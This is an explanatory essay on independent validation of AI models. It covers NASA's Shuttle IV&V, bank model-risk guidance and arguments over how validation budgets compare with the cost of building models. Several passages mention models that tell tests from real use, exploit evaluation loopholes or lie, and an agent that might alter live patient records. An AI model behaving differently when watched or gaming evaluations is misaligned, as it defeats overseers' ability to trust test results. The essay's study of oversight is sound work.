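# Independent validation of AI models: how it is organised and what it should cost relative to building them

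## What independent validation is and how it became separate from building

Independent validation of an AI model means that people who did not build the model, and do not depend on those who did, check whether it is fit for its stated use and whether the claims about it are true. The practice is much older than modern AI. By the 1980s, military and space programmes had begun to hire one organisation to write critical software and another to check it. In 2011, American bank supervisors told banks to keep reviewing their financial models separate from building them, and outside testing of the largest AI models came later.

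### The vocabulary

Suppose a company sells a hospital a coding agent, an AI system that takes a request in plain English (such as "add an allergy field to the discharge form"), edits the hospital's software and runs the tests. The company claims the agent completes most routine requests unaided and never alters live patient records.

Verification is checking whether a system or a company meets a stated requirement. If a hospital's contract forbids an AI agent to write to the live patient database without an engineer's approval, a verifier tries to make the agent do so, reads the logs and reports whether it did. Validation is checking whether the model is fit for its stated use and whether the claims made for it are true. The validator has to consider the hospital's twenty-year-old code, its single engineer on call at night, and what happens when a dose appears on a screen in the wrong unit.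 An agent can meet every requirement in the contract and still be unfit, because the contract may omit something important.

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves, such as running the agent on two hundred of last year's requests and counting the correct results. It supplies evidence for a validation, but the score alone doesn't show whether next year's requests will look like last year's. An audit is a structured examination of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. An auditor would ask the vendor for its incident records and the name of the person who approved the release. Assurance, the broadest of these terms, covers all the work that gives a buyer or a regulator justified confidence in a system, including the four activities above.

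Engineers do not always separate verification from validation. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter in a 1993 National Academies review of the Space Shuttle's software, ties verification to the designers' specifications and validation to the operational goals, but notes that practitioners treat the two as one activity, V&V. When an organisation separate from the developers does this work, it is called independent V&V, or IV&V. The main standard on the subject is IEEE 1012, from the engineers' institute IEEE, and the abstract of its current edition (IEEE 2024) similarly distinguishes conformity to requirements from satisfaction of "intended use and user needs". GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, thought the difference "unimportant except to the theorist". That may have been fair for flight software with thousands of written requirements, but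 it is less fair for an AI model, because nobody can write down in advance everything that a good answer or a good piece of code must satisfy, so a verifier has little to check the model against.

A second set of terms describes who does the checking. In first-party checking, the vendor's engineers test the agent before the sale. In second-party checking, the buyer tests it, as when the hospital's IT department tries the agent on a copy of its systems. A third party neither built the model nor buys it. NASA's safety office assigned IV&V to third parties in 1992, when it described the checker as "neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software".

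American bank supervisors doubted that a model's buyer would be strict enough. They warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, in a text that later became the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). The FDIC insures US bank deposits and supervises many of the smaller banks. A hospital IT department whose managers count closed requests has the same reason to go easy on an agent that closes many of them.

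### Three kinds of independence

A third party may still lack independence, because the vendor can choose it, brief it, lend it the testing tools and withhold its final payment. IEEE 1012 therefore distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and the National Academies committee explained what each requires.

Technical independence means that the validators took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or at least test any they borrow. Without it, they miss the same errors the builders miss. For example, suppose the hospital's validators score the coding agent with the vendor's test program, which counts a change as correct whenever the software still runs. Both the vendor and the validators will miss a change that leaves the software running but makes it show the wrong dose.

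Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation outside the one that builds the system, and that they decide which parts to examine, what methods and schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. The committee also wanted them to report their findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, which leaves the developers no chance to soften the findings first. Without this freedom, checkers examine only what the builder lets them. For example, a vendor could limit the hospital's validators to appointment forms and keep them out of the medication module.

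Financial independence means that someone outside the organisation building the model controls the checkers' budget. Without it, a builder can stop a line of inquiry it dislikes by moving the money elsewhere, without openly forbidding the work.

The committee found four arrangements in use, and only one of them had all three kinds in full.

| Form of IV&V | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
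|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that reports to a part of the customer's organisation outside development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified | A separate company under the same lead contractor or customer office as the developers | Partial | Partial | No |
| Internal | Another team in the developer's company, under different managers | Partial | Partial | No |
| Embedded | Colleagues of the developers, under the same managers | No | No | No |

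The US Navy used classical independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. Embedded IV&V, at the other end of the range, is easy to confuse with the work of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee.

The Air Force told the committee that independent checkers had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that their presence made developers more careful. It had also learned that the farther the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach anyone who could use them. Internal teams already know the system and cost less. NIST, the US standards institute, nonetheless reported that verification and validation (V&V) brings the most benefit when people outside development perform it.

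### NASA moves the checkers out

On-board computers controlled almost every phase of a Space Shuttle flight, and each mission needed changes to thousands of lines of code. After the Challenger accident of January 1986, NASA asked the National Research Council to review the programme's procedures, although nobody had blamed software for the accident. According to GAO, the Council reported in January 1988 that the software work was well run, but objected that the same contractors developed, verified and validated critical software. Two months later a House committee called the lack of independent checking a serious deficiency.

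NASA responded by widening a contract with Intermetrics, a firm that had supplied the compiler for the flight software but had not written the software itself, at $4 million a year. By February 1991 the Shuttle programme office had carried out 6 of the firm's 219 recommendations. It had dismissed the rest, put them off to later versions or not yet reviewed them. The office then planned to stop paying for the work, arguing that the problems found were insignificant or that NASA's own quality checks would have caught them. GAO disagreed and recommended that NASA require independent V&V from an organisation outside the programme office's control. The low number of recommendations carried out is consistent with both positions, since Intermetrics may have had little of importance to report or may have lacked the authority to make anyone act.

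The programme office had evidence on its side. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that IBM, which wrote the primary flight software, caught about 98 per cent of errors through internal checks before the first release of each version, by IBM's own measures. No error in the most severe class, those that could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, had ever appeared in flight. But the outsiders had found seven errors of that class in the scenarios for aborting a launch, six of which the programme accepted as known risks. They also wrote four reports of the same severity on the interface between the primary and backup software, one of which described a way in which all the main engines could have shut down.

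The committee's best example was a near miss in May 1992, on the maiden flight of the Shuttle Endeavour, whose crew set out to meet and repair the Intelsat satellite. The Lambert Targeting Routine, which calculated the rendezvous firings, failed to converge on a solution because it held the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision (numbers with more digits) but the limits on the calculation in single precision. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before ground controllers relayed a value that worked. IBM's programmers had correctly followed NASA's requirements, which specified the precision of those variables, and the code had passed every preflight test. The software met its specification but was unfit for its use, which illustrates the difference between verification and validation that GAO had left to the theorists.

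Intermetrics had come close to finding the fault. The board that controlled the Shuttle's software had earlier asked for a search for this kind of mismatch, and the firm built a tool that found more than 3,400 assignments of mixed precision in the primary software. To save money, the programme office then restricted the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include the Lambert routine. The committee believed that without this restriction Intermetrics "may well have discovered the Lambert error". That is a judgement about something that did not happen, and Intermetrics classed the work as systems engineering, not IV&V. Even so, the case shows how checking can suffer when it lacks managerial and financial independence. The office responsible for flying the Shuttle also decided how much analysis to pay for, so it could limit the search without anyone suppressing a finding.

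In its summary, the National Research Council committee found that the Shuttle's checkers had good technical independence but little of the other two kinds. It told NASA to keep the checkers, whose annual cost had by then fallen to $3.2 million, and to place responsibility for them outside the Shuttle programme and the centres that developed its software. NASA agreed to make the work permanent in its existing form.

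By then a separate facility was being built in Fairmont, West Virginia. Congress had appropriated $12.4 million for it in 1991, SpaceNews reported, and the town was chosen largely because of Senator Robert Byrd, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee. NASA says construction began in the summer of 1992 and the facility opened in October 1993, while SpaceNews puts the official opening in June 1994. In its history of the programme, NASA traces it to recommendations by the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. The recommendations of the 1980s seem to have mattered most, since Congress appropriated the money before the later committee met. It did so in the year the Shuttle office planned to end its IV&V contract, so the separation was due partly to Congress as well as to engineering opinion.

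The facility now takes its functional guidance from NASA's safety office, which is separate from the projects whose software the facility examines, but the facility is still part of the agency that buys that software. *SWE-141*, NASA's handbook entry on the requirement, makes IV&V mandatory for human spaceflight projects, projects with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion, and several other categories. It describes IV&V as "a specialized discipline within software assurance", requires all three kinds of independence, and bars any provider that belongs to a company associated with the developer. However, when NASA's central funds run short, a project that qualifies must either obtain a waiver or pay for its own IV&V, which makes the work depend on the project's money again.

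### Banks and "effective challenge"

Banks developed a similar separation, although their validators are commonly colleagues of the developers, because a bank often builds a model for its own use, such as approving loans or estimating losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating such models in 2000. On 4 April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the much broader *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. Supervisors use "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

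The supervisors wrote that validators should generally be people who are not responsible for developing or using the model and have no stake in whether it passes. They were less strict about this than NASA's reviewers. In the version that OCC (2011) sent to its banks, independence is "not an end in itself", and actions and outcomes matter more than reporting lines. Developers may do part of the validation if an independent party reviews it critically and adds its own checks.

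The supervisors' concern was "effective challenge", which the FDIC text explains as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when validators are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence means enough technical skill to find what is wrong. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. The hospital would need a validator whose pay does not depend on the purchase, who can read the agent's changes to the code, and whose objection can delay the contract.

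The bank supervisors added a requirement for influence, which the three kinds of independence don't cover and which is probably their most useful addition. A team can have its own staff, management and budget and still be ignored. The OCC text's practical test is whether there is a pattern of actual cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use of one. Intermetrics, which had 6 of its 219 recommendations adopted, would have done badly on this test. The supervisors also said that a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model should not use it, or should allow its use only under very tight constraints, until the bank had resolved them, and should reject the model if it could not.

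On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 text with the shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies kept the concept of effective challenge, which now calls for people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. Incentives no longer appear in the definition, although the agencies still mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. They also keep internal audit separate from validation. Auditors judge whether a bank manages model risk rigorously, and generally do not repeat the validators' work.

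In most other respects the new text is looser. The agencies expect it to matter chiefly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, though they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the frequency now varies with the model and its purpose. The agencies also say that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This can be read as the old point that independence is not an end in itself, but it also gives banks more room to keep validators close to developers.

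In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. For the excluded systems, the agencies say a bank's existing risk-management practices should guide its choice of controls. The OCC repeated the exclusion when it announced the new text and rescinded its 2011 bulletin.

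If the hospital's vendor sold the same coding agent to a large bank, the guidance would cover the bank's credit-scoring model but not the agent. This may matter little in practice, because the 2011 definition already required a model's output to be quantitative, and a system that writes code did not fit that definition well. But the agencies also hold that risk rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, and by that logic, novelty is a poor reason to leave a system out.

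In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own expectations in May 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect a year later. The statement applies to banks allowed to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Independent model validation is the fourth of its five principles.

When outsiders first tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, the companies that trained them had no comparable supervisor. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would submit their systems to internal and external security testing before release. Both steps were voluntary. Those who make the comparable-investment argument want a much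 larger effort, because they hold that independent validation needs resources of the same order as model building.

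## The argument that validation needs resources comparable to model building

Hardly any author asks for validation budgets equal to development budgets. People who want far more independent checking usually ask for validators as skilled as the developers, validators with the developers' access to the model, or a fixed share of AI spending for safety. These demands differ enormously in cost. Giving ten outsiders an employee's access to a model costs little compared with training it, while building a second model to check the first could cost as much as the first.

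### Who asks for what

The demand that validators be as skilled as developers comes from banking. Greg Kirczenow, senior director of AI model risk management at the Royal Bank of Canada, told RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research institute, that people who challenge developers "must be at the same level as the developers". He was describing one bank's internal reviewers and made no claim about their budget.

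Calls for equal access come mostly from people who write about frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted regulators to require frontier developers to give external auditors on-site access to their models from the start of development, including the ability to inspect the internals and fine-tune the models (train them further). *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, would give outside risk assessors the same access as an employee.

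Access of this kind does not require computing power on the developer's scale. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation, requires adequate resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring that evaluators have enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing, enough time to be thorough, and control over their scope, methods and presentation of results.

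The best-known demand for a fixed share is also in the paper by Bengio and colleagues. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and described this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". "Comparable" is loose here, since spending a third on safety could leave twice as much for capabilities.

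The proposed third was also meant for much more than validation. The paper lists nine areas of research for the money, including making models robust in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, and defending society against misuse. Only three of the nine concern testing or assessment: evaluating dangerous capabilities, evaluating whether a model is inclined to use them, and assessing risk in a social context. Even in those three areas, the paper calls for research into better methods, and it reserves none of the money for outsiders. A company could meet the target using only its own staff. The paper therefore does not propose spending one-third on independent validation.

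Other fixed shares have the same limitation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI (making it pursue the goals people intend). The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require frontier companies to spend about 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research with published results, rising to about 25 per cent. In its worked example, 25 per cent goes to safety research, 70 per cent to serving outside customers and 5 per cent to making models more capable. Safety research would get five times as much computing power as capability research, but outside auditors would mainly check that companies kept to the shares.

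*The Billion-Dollar Training vs. Thousand-Dollar Testing Gap*, an article on the technology news site gentic.news, comes closest to calling for equal spending on validation and model building. It calls for evaluation resources "proportional to" training investments, which is weak support for parity because a validation budget fixed at one per cent of training spending would also be proportional. Since the case for comparable investment has little authority behind it, it has to rest on its arguments.

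### Skill and access

Kirczenow argues that validators should be as skilled as model builders because people find it hard to see their own biases, so a bank needs a second group of experts to check the first. He thinks this check is more valuable for more complex models. He also found such experts hard to hire. In his experience, people with statistics degrees face a steep learning curve with machine-learning models, though many assume they can master them quickly. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reports a survey with a similar finding, in which about 72 per cent of respondents named talent as a challenge in validation, more than the 63 per cent who named costs.

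This is a good argument for paying validators what developers earn, since anyone able to find a subtle fault in a coding agent could probably get a job building one. It does not show that a company needs as many validators as developers. If a company employs 500 developers, 20 validators on the same salaries would add 4 per cent to the developer payroll.

Validators also need skills beyond those of the developers. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification organisations, describes AI evaluation as a new discipline in which knowledge of the field of use counts as much as engineering. The hospital from the previous section, which wants to buy a coding agent, would need someone who understands prescribing as well as someone who can read the agent's code. The vendor may employ nobody who understands prescribing, in which case matching the vendor's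 team would be the wrong target.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much access and computing power help an auditor. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), one at a time.

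The results depended on the task. When the probes estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. When they tested whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to some other input, access was decisive. When they tried to detect lies by large language models, seeing one hidden layer was crucial, and more data and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, more computing power helped, but deeper access did not always help.

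The lie-detection audit covered four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest probe had 30,000, or about one for every 800,000 in the smallest model. The audit required more resources than this ratio suggests, because the researchers also had to run the large models and needed replies already labelled as honest or false, which a validator facing a new kind of deception will not have. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that an auditor needs a model similar in size to the one under audit. Goyal and colleagues also found that the three resources can partly replace one another, so a company that refuses to expose its model's internals might offer many more queries instead.

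Who controls the resources may matter more than how large they are. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from between 2022 and 2025. Where evaluators designed the tests but someone else controlled the computing power, data, funding or model access, the evaluators had at most partial independence. Comparable investment in the form of computing credits that the developer can cancel would therefore fund a lot of testing but give evaluators little independence.

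### Building a second model as the check

Only one of the proposed validation methods, building a rival model (which bankers call a "challenger"), costs about as much as building the original. Hughes (2019) proposed it in *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, after his team at Moody's Analytics had to settle a dispute at a financial institution. The internal validators had failed a model because it did badly on their usual statistical tests. Hughes's team built a challenger, found it different but not clearly better, and passed the original. He thought the outcome was right but the process was expensive, slow and bad for morale.

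Hughes's alternative starts with two independent teams, each told to build the best model it can. The team whose model does the task better writes the main documentation. The losing team writes the validation report, using its own model as the main challenger and drawing much of the content from the debate over which model won. Hughes expected the competition to make both teams build better models. He also expected the losing team to be a fairer critic, because it would have just struggled with the same problems.

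He gave no figures for the cost. Two teams doing the same task should cost roughly twice as much as one, minus the cost of the separate validation they replace. That could be a reasonable price for a bank's loss-forecasting model, which may take a few analysts some months to build. If a frontier model costs $500 million to build, a second model built only to check it would cost another $500 million.

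The method also has weaknesses that more money would not fix. Two teams that learn from the same data may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement falsely reassuring. A contest between two models shows which is better, but both may be unfit for use. Hughes accepted this because he thought all models are ultimately invalid and the aim should be to find the best one. A hospital can't take that view of an agent that edits its medication screens, because it can choose to buy none. For general-purpose AI, competing companies have already built the rival models, so a validator can give the same two hundred hospital requests to three vendors' agents and study where they disagree, paying only to use them.

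### Rare failures need many runs

A stronger ground for heavy spending comes from statistics. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *f* of the requests it will meet in use, and each test run is an independent draw from those requests. The chance that it passes all *n* runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *f* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since at any higher failure rate the validator would have seen at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. Setting

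(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three in statistics, if the hospital's agent handles all two hundred of last year's requests correctly, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 1.5 per cent, or three requests in two hundred. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the validator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the validator needs about 47,000 runs to reach the same bound.

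At an assumed $10 a run, 30,000 runs cost $300,000. That is a lot for a hospital but 0.03 per cent of the cost of a model that took $1 billion to build. The cost of testing rises in proportion to the strictness of the bound, so showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million would cost $30 million. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Showing that by testing alone, at $10 a run and one run per flight-hour, would take 3 billion runs without a failure and cost $30 billion, which is more than almost anyone would pay to build the system being tested.

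The rule of three therefore supports large budgets for some claims and small ones for others. The cost depends on the failure rate that users can tolerate and the number of separate uses for which they want a guarantee. At the same assumed price per run, a validator who wanted the 1 in 10,000 bound for each of a hundred kinds of work would pay $30 million. The size of the model affects the cost only because larger models are more expensive to run.

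The calculation also overstates how much the tests show. Thirty thousand runs made by rewording the same two hundred requests are not independent, and a hostile user does not pick requests at random. If the model behaves differently when it is being tested, the bound doesn't apply to real use at all. Spending more on the same kind of run would not fix any of these problems.

### Harm that falls on other people

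The economist Steven Shavell supplied the theory behind the claim that developers left to themselves will check too little. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm prevented. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that this incentive is weaker when victims may never sue or the company may be unable to pay in full. Both conditions apply to the hospital's agent. A patient harmed by a wrong dose may never learn that an AI system edited the screen, and a small vendor would go bankrupt before it had compensated a hundred such patients.

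Shavell was writing about precautions against accidents in general, and checking a product before release is one such precaution. But in the same model, regulation also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little about the risk. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each approach costs to administer.

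For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. The developer usually knows more about its model than any official does, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, and victims might be unable to trace them to one model, which favours direct rules. Independent validation could give officials or courts some of the knowledge that the developer would otherwise keep to itself. Shavell's argument is a good reason to expect too little checking, and perhaps the best reason to make developers pay for more. But it can't show how much more, and it gives no reason to measure the right amount against the cost of building.

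### Why checking may cost less than building

The most obvious objection to giving validation resources comparable to model building is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A computer may be unable to find the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number, but anyone who has them can check them by multiplying. Likewise, a hospital engineer can open the discharge form and see in a minute whether the agent added the allergy field.

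This works for single outputs and for flaws that someone has already found, but it works badly for claims that something never happens. The vendor in the example claims that its agent never alters live patient records. One log entry could refute that claim, but no number of clean logs could prove it. Bengio and colleagues likewise argued that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because it may appear in slightly different settings or after further training. Much of what people want from validation is assurance that something will not happen, so the objection is weaker than it first appears.

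Another objection is that validators can reuse their tests, while each new model needs its own training run. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation company Forum AI reuses its tests. Forum AI spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in various fields about how they judge AI answers, and turned their reasoning into written standards. It aims to keep about 65 per cent of each test set unchanged from one round to the next. The interviews are a fixed cost, so their cost per model falls as more models are tested.

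Validators may be able to reuse tests from one validation to the next, but not findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions examined. When the vendor updates its agent, or a second hospital with different software buys it, somebody has to reassess it. Reusing tests therefore makes each validation cheaper, but many validations are still needed. Tests also lose their value if developers see them and train models to pass them, which is why Forum AI keeps its test sets secret.

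Automation is the newest of these objections, and some evidence now supports it. Forum AI gives an existing AI system the experts' standards and adjusts its instructions, without training a new model, until its verdicts match those of human experts. Goldfarb and colleagues tested these automated judges on AI answers about the news. They measured agreement with experts by the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it catches. A perfect judge scores 1. The judges scored 0.81 at sorting cited sources into six types, 0.97 at recognising state-controlled outlets, and 0.86 at deciding whether an answer was politically neutral.

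AI systems that wrote their own marking rules without the experts' help did far worse. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources, while two unguided coding agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. So automation reduced the experts' work but did not remove the need for them.

These results call for caution. They come from a company's white paper on its own method, on test sets of about 150 items. When the guided judge rated the sourcing of whole answers, its ratings correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'. The company had not yet validated a judge for factual accuracy, which is closer to what a hospital would need.

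An automated judge's errors matter especially when failures are rare. If the judge catches 80 per cent of real failures, the validator needs about 37,500 runs without an alarm to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, instead of 30,000. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of good runs, people will have to check about 375 of them. That is still far less work than reading all 37,500, so automation should cut the cost of testing considerably wherever experts can first establish how often the judge is wrong.

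### Spending that follows risk

The most serious objection is that the cost of building a model is the wrong measure of how much to spend on validating it, even though validation may deserve a great deal of money. Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluation "must be proportionate to the risks posed in use". They give the example of a model that one employer uses to screen job applicants and another uses to draft emails. The model cost the same to build in both cases, but perhaps only the first use needs an independent check. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, an article on Risk.net, reports banks' complaints that they are spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance.

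A small calculation makes the objection precise. Let *V* be the money spent on validation, *p* the probability that the model has a serious flaw, and *L* the loss if that flaw reaches users. Let *k* be the detection rate, defined so that after spending *V* the chance of having missed the flaw is exp(−*kV*). Early spending then finds more than later spending does. Someone who counts all the costs, whoever bears them, should choose *V* to minimise

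*V* + *pL*·exp(−*kV*).

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected loss that remains. The derivative with respect to *V* is 1 − *kpL*·exp(−*kV*). Setting it to zero gives exp(*kV*) = *kpL*, and therefore

*V* = ln(*kpL*)/*k*

whenever *kpL* is greater than 1. At that point another dollar of checking prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If *kpL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, and the best *V* is zero. The cost of building appears nowhere in the answer, because the developer has paid it whether or not anyone finds the flaw.

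The following table uses invented values to show how the formula behaves. The chance of a serious flaw, *p*, is 0.1 in every row. The third column gives 1/*k*, the spending that cuts the chance of missing such a flaw by about 63 per cent.

| Case | Loss *L* | 1/*k* | Best spending *V* | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 billion | $50 million | about $150 million | 5% |
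| Ten times the loss | $100 billion | $50 million | about $265 million | 0.5% |
| Better testing tools | $10 billion | $25 million | about $92 million | 2.5% |
| Model harder to test | $10 billion | $100 million | about $230 million | 10% |
| Developer bears a tenth of the loss | $1 billion to the developer | $50 million | about $35 million | 50% |

A loss ten times as large would justify only about $115 million more in validation spending, because each further round of testing finds less than the one before. The $150 million in the starting case would be one and a half times the cost of building a $100 million model, but 15 per cent of the cost of building a $1 billion model. Spending as much on validation as on building would therefore be too little for the cheaper model and far too much for the more expensive one.

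The last row puts numbers on Shavell's argument. A developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will spend about $35 million on validation instead of the $150 million that would be best for society, and will accept a 50% chance of missing the flaw. If it expects to pay for a twentieth or less, the most profitable amount of validation is zero. The shortfall can therefore be very large even though the right amount doesn't depend on the cost of building.

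More spending is not always justified when testing is harder. If 1/*k* rose to $1 billion in the starting case, *kpL* would equal 1 and the best *V* would fall to zero, because each dollar would buy too little detection to be worth spending. The flaw would still be as likely and as costly as before, so the sensible response would be to restrict the model or keep it off the market. The formula does not include those options.

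The formula also assumes that somebody acts on a finding in time to prevent the loss, which bank supervisors had to demand explicitly under the name of effective challenge. It treats a catastrophe as just a large financial loss, and it requires values for *p*, *L* and *k* that nobody has for a frontier model. It is therefore more useful for showing what should influence a validation budget than for setting one.

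### What would bring the cost of building back in

Build cost would matter if it changed one of those three values. It would most likely change *k*, because a larger model may do more things and so have more places where a flaw could be missed. Suppose that each round of testing that cuts the chance of a miss by 63 per cent costs a tenth of what the model cost to build. With the loss held at $10 billion, the best amount to spend on validation is then $150 million for a $500 million model and $230 million for a $1 billion model. The amount rises with build cost, but falls as a share of it from 30 to 23 per cent.

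The share stays constant only if the loss also grows in proportion to build cost, perhaps because people give more expensive models more important work. On the same invented numbers, if the loss is twenty times the build cost, the best spending is 30 per cent of build cost at every size. The best spending would equal the build cost if, for instance, each round of testing cost a third of the build and the expected loss were nearly seven times the build cost. Such a model could exist, but a general rule of equal spending would make sense only if most models were like that.

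Some evidence suggests that testing is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that reliable testing before release had become more difficult, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. That would lower *k* for more capable models. But the same report attributes a growing part of recent progress to techniques applied after initial training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. Longer computation makes every test run more expensive without adding to the cost of training, so the cost of building a model may now be a less reliable guide to the cost of testing it.

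Gan reaches a related result with a much more complex model, in which a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting delay and the loss of services to customers. How much computing power should go to safety depends on the risk and those lost services, not on past spending on capability. But Gan also assumes that the progress of safety research depends on its share of the company's computing power, whatever the absolute amount. Anyone who accepts that assumption has a reason to measure safety research as a share of computing power. The assumption concerns research, however, and a validator's 30,000 clean runs provide the same evidence whatever fraction of the developer's computers they used.

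A fixed share is a crude rule, but it may still work better in practice than a precise one based on guesses about *p* and *L*, because people can enforce it. The AI Futures Project considers limits based on assessed risk ideal, but warns that risk assessments are subjective, that companies will press assessors for lenient answers, and that a government could abuse them. An auditor can measure a share of computing power. Gan's simulations also suggest that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

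Even so, the rule would need a number, and neither the one-third proposed in 2023 nor the 25 per cent proposed in 2026 was derived from the cost of finding flaws. A company could also meet a fixed share by describing much of its ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would deter this by making companies publish the results of that work, which competitors could then use. Spending on independent validation is easier to verify, because a payment to an outside organisation is easier to identify than the purpose of an experiment inside the company.

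## What other industries spend on checking compared with building

Industries that have checked complex products for decades are one possible starting point for setting validation's share of spending. Chip companies devote about half of a design project's time to checking. In the early 1990s, NASA spent about 3 per cent of the Space Shuttle's software budget on independent checkers. The figures differ so much mainly because the chip figure includes checking by the builder's own engineers, while the Shuttle figure covers only a separate firm's work.

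Comparisons between industries often lump together checking by the builder's own staff, by an independent unit inside the builder's organisation, and by an outside body. For the hospital's coding agent, the checkers could be the vendor's test engineers, a review department at the vendor with its own managers and budget, or a laboratory with no ties to the vendor. If the vendor spent half its budget on test engineers, it would be checking heavily, but the hospital would still have to rely on the vendor's own claim that the agent was safe.

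### Half of a chip project

Most chips can't be changed once they are made, so engineers first simulate the design and look for cases where it departs from the specification. They call this functional verification. Siemens, which sells verification software, surveys engineers about it with Wilson Research Group. In the latest edition, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, verification took roughly half of project time across 604 participants. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* put the average at 53 per cent in 2018 and reported no significant change since 2012, although designs had become larger and more complex.

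Checking appears to take an even larger share of the work when measured by staffing. According to Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, an average project had about one verification engineer for each design engineer at its peak, and five to one was not unusual for processors. Design engineers also spent 49 per cent of their time on verification. If these peak ratios held throughout a project and verification engineers did nothing else, checking would take about 75 per cent of all engineering time at one to one and about 92 per cent at five to one. These estimates are rough, since peak headcount is a poor guide to staffing over the whole project. They still show that the ratio of checking to building depends heavily on whether it is measured in calendar time or staff time.

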